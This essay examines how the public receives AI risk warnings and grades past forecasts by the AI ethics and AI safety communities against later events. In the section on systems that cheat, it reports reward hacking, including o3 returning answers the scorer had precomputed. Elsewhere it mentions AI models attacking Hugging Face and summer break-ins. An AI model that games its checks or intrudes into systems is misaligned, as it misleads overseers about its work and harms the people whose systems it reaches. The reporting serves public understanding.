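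Emily Bender and other critics argue that human terms for software, such as "hallucination", mislead the public. The main experiment tested the effect of such wording on another 718 people. Some read that nobody understands how AI models "think", and others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The choice of words made little or no immediate difference to their opinions, though years of reading such language might.

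*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The study measured which messages people found compelling, not whether their opinions changed, so the least popular message might still have changed minds. Each subject had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health category.

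The result isn't a clear victory for the ethics community either, because messages about inequality also did poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction themselves, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Under their plan, concern about present harms would help the safety community's cause, contrary to the distraction claim that the two compete.

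*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a 2023 test that suggested vivid stories raise concern about AI, particularly when they show how the danger affects individual people.

### Executives, scientists and journalists

The most direct evidence on warnings from company heads comes from focus groups that Engagious held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, described in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

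In August the firm replaced the three executives in its script with an account of OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. The account was much more persuasive and horrified many participants. However, Engagious did not assign the scripts at random. The August sessions were new discussions held a few weeks later, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

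In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) had 2,142 Americans read either a message that AI would help the environment, a message that it would harm it, or nothing. They randomised whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The warning lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The messenger made a difference to only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance.

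This suggests that content can matter far more than the speaker, but the two speakers were not very different. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate. An AI executive and a researcher who has just resigned differ much more in what they stand to gain. People may also believe almost anyone about electricity use, but be more selective about whom they believe when the claim is that humanity could die out.

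*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found a similar result for messages on other policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Among 1,601 Americans, the messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI model or a human policy expert as the author.

When a poll quotes a famous person, it's unclear whether respondents are reacting to the speaker or the words. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 60% of American voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment, while 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. The Pope may have more credibility than Hawley, but his statement was also much harder to disagree with.

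### Lessons from other sciences

Few experiments vary who gives an AI warning, so research on other scientists has to fill some of the gap. *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) asked 1,005 American adults in March 2020 to choose between pairs of imaginary scientists for a local advisory board. The scientists' sex, race, field and employer varied at random, and half the respondents also saw each scientist's political party.

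Respondents who saw no party affiliation were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a scientist from a university than one from the government. Scientists in industry did worse when respondents judged whether they cared about the public's interests. Democrats favoured universities, while Republicans favoured industry. An academic such as Bengio might therefore have an advantage over an Anthropic employee among Democrats but not among Republicans.

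The scientist's sex and race made little difference on average, though respondents slightly preferred women and Black scientists to white men. Democrats were 8 points more likely to choose a woman, and Republicans were 6 points less likely. This is some evidence against the idea that the public treated Gebru and Hinton differently simply because of their sex and race. But people may judge a hypothetical scientist more fairly than a real one in an argument, and the experiment did not test how Gebru's managers judged her.

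Respondents paid less attention to a scientist's field and employer when they knew the scientist's party. Republicans favoured only Republican scientists, while Democrats liked Democrats and independents about equally. If Trump's "hoax" posts make a warning about AI look like a sign of party loyalty, a university job may add less to the speaker's credibility than it did before. The experiment can't confirm this, because the scientists in it gave no warnings and none worked on AI.

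Research on climate scientists is more relevant to people who campaign. Most of the studies that Messling and colleagues review found that advocacy didn't reduce scientists' public credibility, and the findings were most reassuring for widely accepted aims such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. One study found that advocacy might subtly affect how objective scientists seemed, although public trust in them didn't change. Another proposed that scientists could gain trust by presenting policies as options instead of demands. By that standard, signing an open letter that demands an immediate pause is riskier than publishing a report that compares a pause with compulsory testing.

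These results probably carry over best to academics who ask for something popular, such as independent safety standards. They carry over less well to a proposed ban on superintelligence, which is closer to the contested case of nuclear power. They are a poor guide to AI company staff, because climate scientists don't usually work for oil companies. Americans also trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists to begin with.

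A direct test would give all participants the same warning and vary only the name and job of the speaker, who would be an academic, a chief executive, a former employee or an ethics advocate. If answers on a five-point scale varied as much as in Field's survey, the test would need about 9,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a point between any given pair of speakers.

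## Warnings and forecasts checked against events

Listeners can also judge speakers by whether their earlier predictions came true. Both communities have issued warnings for long enough that outsiders can now check some of them.

Selective quotation could make either community look wise or foolish, so the table applies the same rule to both. It includes a claim if a prominent member of the community made it publicly on a known date, it was widely discussed, and outsiders can observe at least part of what it describes. The verdicts follow the claim's original wording. "Borne out" means the thing described had happened by December 2026. "Not borne out" means a deadline passed without it happening or the evidence went the other way, and "undecided" covers everything else.

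Most of the AI ethics claims come from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that Google wanted Gebru to withdraw. The others come from "Gender Shades" (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, and "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), by Bender and Alexander Koller. The AI safety claims come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-2, Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon, and the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

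| Community | Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | After a faulty face match, "someone could be wrongfully accused of a crime" | Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018 | Borne out |
| Ethics | Completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM" (language model) | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Not borne out |
| Ethics | Language models will "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input" | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Borne out |
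| Ethics | The cost of large models will "erect barriers to entry" | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Borne out |
| Ethics | "No actual language understanding is taking place" | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Undecided |
| Ethics | Programs that "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms" | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Borne out |
| Safety | An AI system may "game its reward function" | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Borne out |
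| Safety | GPT-2 is too risky to release in full because of "malicious applications" | OpenAI, 2019 | Not borne out |
| Safety | In two to three years AI may "fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological attack | Amodei, 2023 | Undecided |
| Safety | AI agents in 2025 will be impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable" | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Borne out |
| Safety | The best score on a leading coding test will reach 85% by mid-2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Not borne out |
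| Safety | AI "could kill all humans", with a chance above 10% within a decade | Hubinger, 2026 | Undecided |

Twelve hand-picked claims can't show how often either community is right. Some were also much easier to get right than others, since a warning of a "risk" is more likely to prove correct than a forecast of a specific score and month.

### Faces, bias and cost

Buolamwini and Gebru tested how accurately three companies' software classified people as men or women, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The software mainly misclassified darker-skinned women. Matching a face to a suspect is a different task, but when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 matching algorithms in 2019, many gave false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

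In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to video of a shoplifter. Reporters have since found several similar American cases, mostly involving Black people. Error rates are only part of the cause. The police also treated a match as proof, and the most accurate algorithms in the government's test showed little difference in error rates between groups.

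"Stochastic Parrots" explained how bias gets into a language model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. For GPT-3, it filtered a much larger collection to favour pages that resembled those. Another dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly sexual ones, which probably removed a lot of writing by gay and transgender people.

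In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave five language models statements in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in imaginary trials. Training with human feedback had made the models more polite about Black people without removing this prejudice. It is harder to show that models amplify the bias in their training text, because companies rarely disclose that text.

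"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was right that the largest models would become too expensive for most researchers to train. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. But the paper also cited a badly wrong estimate that training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times an average person's yearly emissions. Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, later calculated that the figure was 88 times too high for Google's own data centres, which would make it about 3 tonnes. Dean had an interest in the result, but the correction supports his complaint that the paper neglected work on efficiency.

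### Do language models understand?

Bender and colleagues argued that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a language model sees only the forms during training. It therefore strings words together according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because people automatically look for an intention behind fluent text. Good evidence supported some of this at the time. Google's BERT had scored well on a test of reasoning by relying on clues such as the word "not", and did no better than chance once researchers removed those clues.

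A year earlier, Bender and Koller had made a claim that was easier to check. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they said that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers reliably when their paper appeared.

"Stochastic Parrots" forecast that companies would keep building bigger language models for as long as size improved performance, but did not predict that the models would stop improving. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who does not clearly belong to either community, was bolder in a 2022 essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

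Predictions that AI progress would stall early were wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics questions, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

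These results weaken the argument that readers supply the meaning, since a proof is valid or invalid however generously someone reads it. They don't settle whether the models understand anything, because people disagree about what understanding is. A defender of the paper could reply that today's systems are no longer pure language models. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, segyges thinks this reply would concede a lot. The paper being defended defined language models as systems trained to predict strings of text, so either its argument doesn't cover the most advanced systems, which are also trained in other ways, or people are applying it to systems its premises don't describe.

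Bender still holds the original view. Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that people who see "reasoning" in a language model are misinterpreting a system that repeatedly outputs likely next words. It also objects that claims about abilities extrapolate from a limited set of tests. That was a fair criticism of BERT, but it fits the mathematics less well, because an open problem has no known answer for a model to have picked up. In August Bender (2026) called for "firm 'AI' resistance", a position that doesn't depend on whether the technology works.

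Mitchell published an update whose title denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. Salvaggio (2026), who respects the original "stochastic parrots" paper, went through its central passage sentence by sentence. Salvaggio points out that the passage describes what a model's text is based on, not everything a larger system can do. Salvaggio had the most trouble with the claim that the text is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind, since an industry now adjusts these systems to please an imagined reader.

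### Chatbots and vulnerable users

"Stochastic Parrots" called the imitation of human behaviour a "bright line" in ethical AI development. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother sued, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. Another family sued OpenAI in 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI estimated that year that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

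None of this shows how many deaths chatbots cause, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot when they have nobody else to talk to. The paper also deserves only partial credit for foresight, because its examples were extremist recruitment, racist text and faulty translation, and it did not mention lonely teenagers.

### GPT-2 and systems that cheat

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

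OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, though OpenAI had admitted that it wasn't sure withholding the full model was right and called the decision an experiment. The general worry was sound, since scammers and propagandists later used better models in the ways OpenAI had feared. "Stochastic Parrots" similarly warned that GPT-3 could cheaply fill extremist message boards with posts. Both communities made much the same prediction, but the safety community gets most of the ridicule because OpenAI attached its prediction to a model that was too weak.

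The safety community's best prediction was about reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a badly written goal. *Concrete Problems* imagined a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess and therefore switches off its vision. Later in 2016, OpenAI described an AI player in a boat-racing game that drove in circles and kept hitting the same targets, scoring about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it sometimes found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated. The idea was not new, since programmers had seen simpler systems do this for decades, but the safety community was right that more capable systems would keep doing it.

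### Forecasts of rapid progress

*AI 2027* described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and then, in one of its two endings, destroying humanity. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. The best coding score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecasts, but they published the individual predictions and results.

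The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has moved its dates in both directions. In November 2025 it added a note explaining that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year for human-level AI, while their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of it arriving, were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made it slightly earlier still.

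The biggest change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They changed their forecasts mainly because of a METR report, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had used their most aggressive model to put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, so they had been both too cautious and too confident in their model. METR's estimate is rough, since METR would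 not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

Other forecasters did worse. In a survey in December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world politics, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

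Todd has an interest in the result, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But Todd also reports having given the mathematical breakthrough only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath and a result of 40.7%, though the same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

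AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions, gives a less flattering count. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September had come true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. With so few cases, the true success rate of such predictions could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic.

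### Why a good record can mislead

A warning may prevent what it predicts. After "Gender Shades", Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the same companies again. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. They also tested Amazon, which the first study had not included, and found an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. The contrast suggests that Microsoft and IBM improved partly because the first study had named them. Someone who looked only at Microsoft's new software might conclude that the original warning had been exaggerated.

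Amodei's warning about biological attacks raises the same difficulty. His deadline passed in July 2026 without any known large attack that used AI. But in 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. One would expect no attack if the safeguards worked, but also if the danger was never serious.

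An extinction forecast can't be confirmed in time to be useful, and it is almost as hard to refute. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Hubinger is right to put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and that a sceptic is right to put it at zero. A decade without extinction would lower the listener's belief in Hubinger's estimate only from 50% to about 47%.

Correctly forecasting what AI can do does not prove a forecast of harm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI by 2030, and a 20% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived. The chance of such a catastrophe is then 8%. If rapid progress raises the first figure to 90%, the total rises to 18%, but the 20% hasn't changed and still needs its own evidence. Todd found that forecasters who misjudged AI's abilities were still right that it would have no large effect on economic growth or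 employment by now. Similarly, Bender's mistake about arithmetic is no reason to doubt that Robert Williams was arrested.

### Do audiences keep score?

Funders have punished AI researchers for broken promises before. Bender's entry recounts that enthusiastic predictions led to disappointing results, and that after critical reports in 1966 and 1973, funders in the United States and Britain made deep cuts. By 2016 people were citing this history of hype as a reason to discount new forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, examined whether they were right to do so.

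Critics of the safety community use old false alarms against it. Two days after Coxon resigned, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt (2026), *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. In 2016 Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton has admitted the error. It is a good reason to doubt his predictions about jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people can control an AI more intelligent than they are.

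Some of this criticism comes from inside the community. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should defer less to Eliezer Yudkowsky. One reason he gave was that the young Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default.

Audiences also react to single events. Some readers moved towards the view that AI is a "normal" technology after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who hold that view, replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers might have misunderstood it, because it does not depend on one product. The safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than usual but without very large jumps. Sympathisers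 of the ethics community have also adjusted their views. *On Flocks*, from Cybernetic Forests, describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of AI agents.

These examples show that some critics and specialists remember failed predictions, but they are weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect among the public. After more than seven years of warnings following GPT-2, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about human survival. However, that summer's break-ins by AI models could have raised concern enough to hide any drop caused by failed predictions.

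People also remember some mistakes much more easily than others. A critic can hold Hinton to a vivid sentence about radiologists, but can't hold any one researcher to the median answer of 2054, which came from an anonymous survey.
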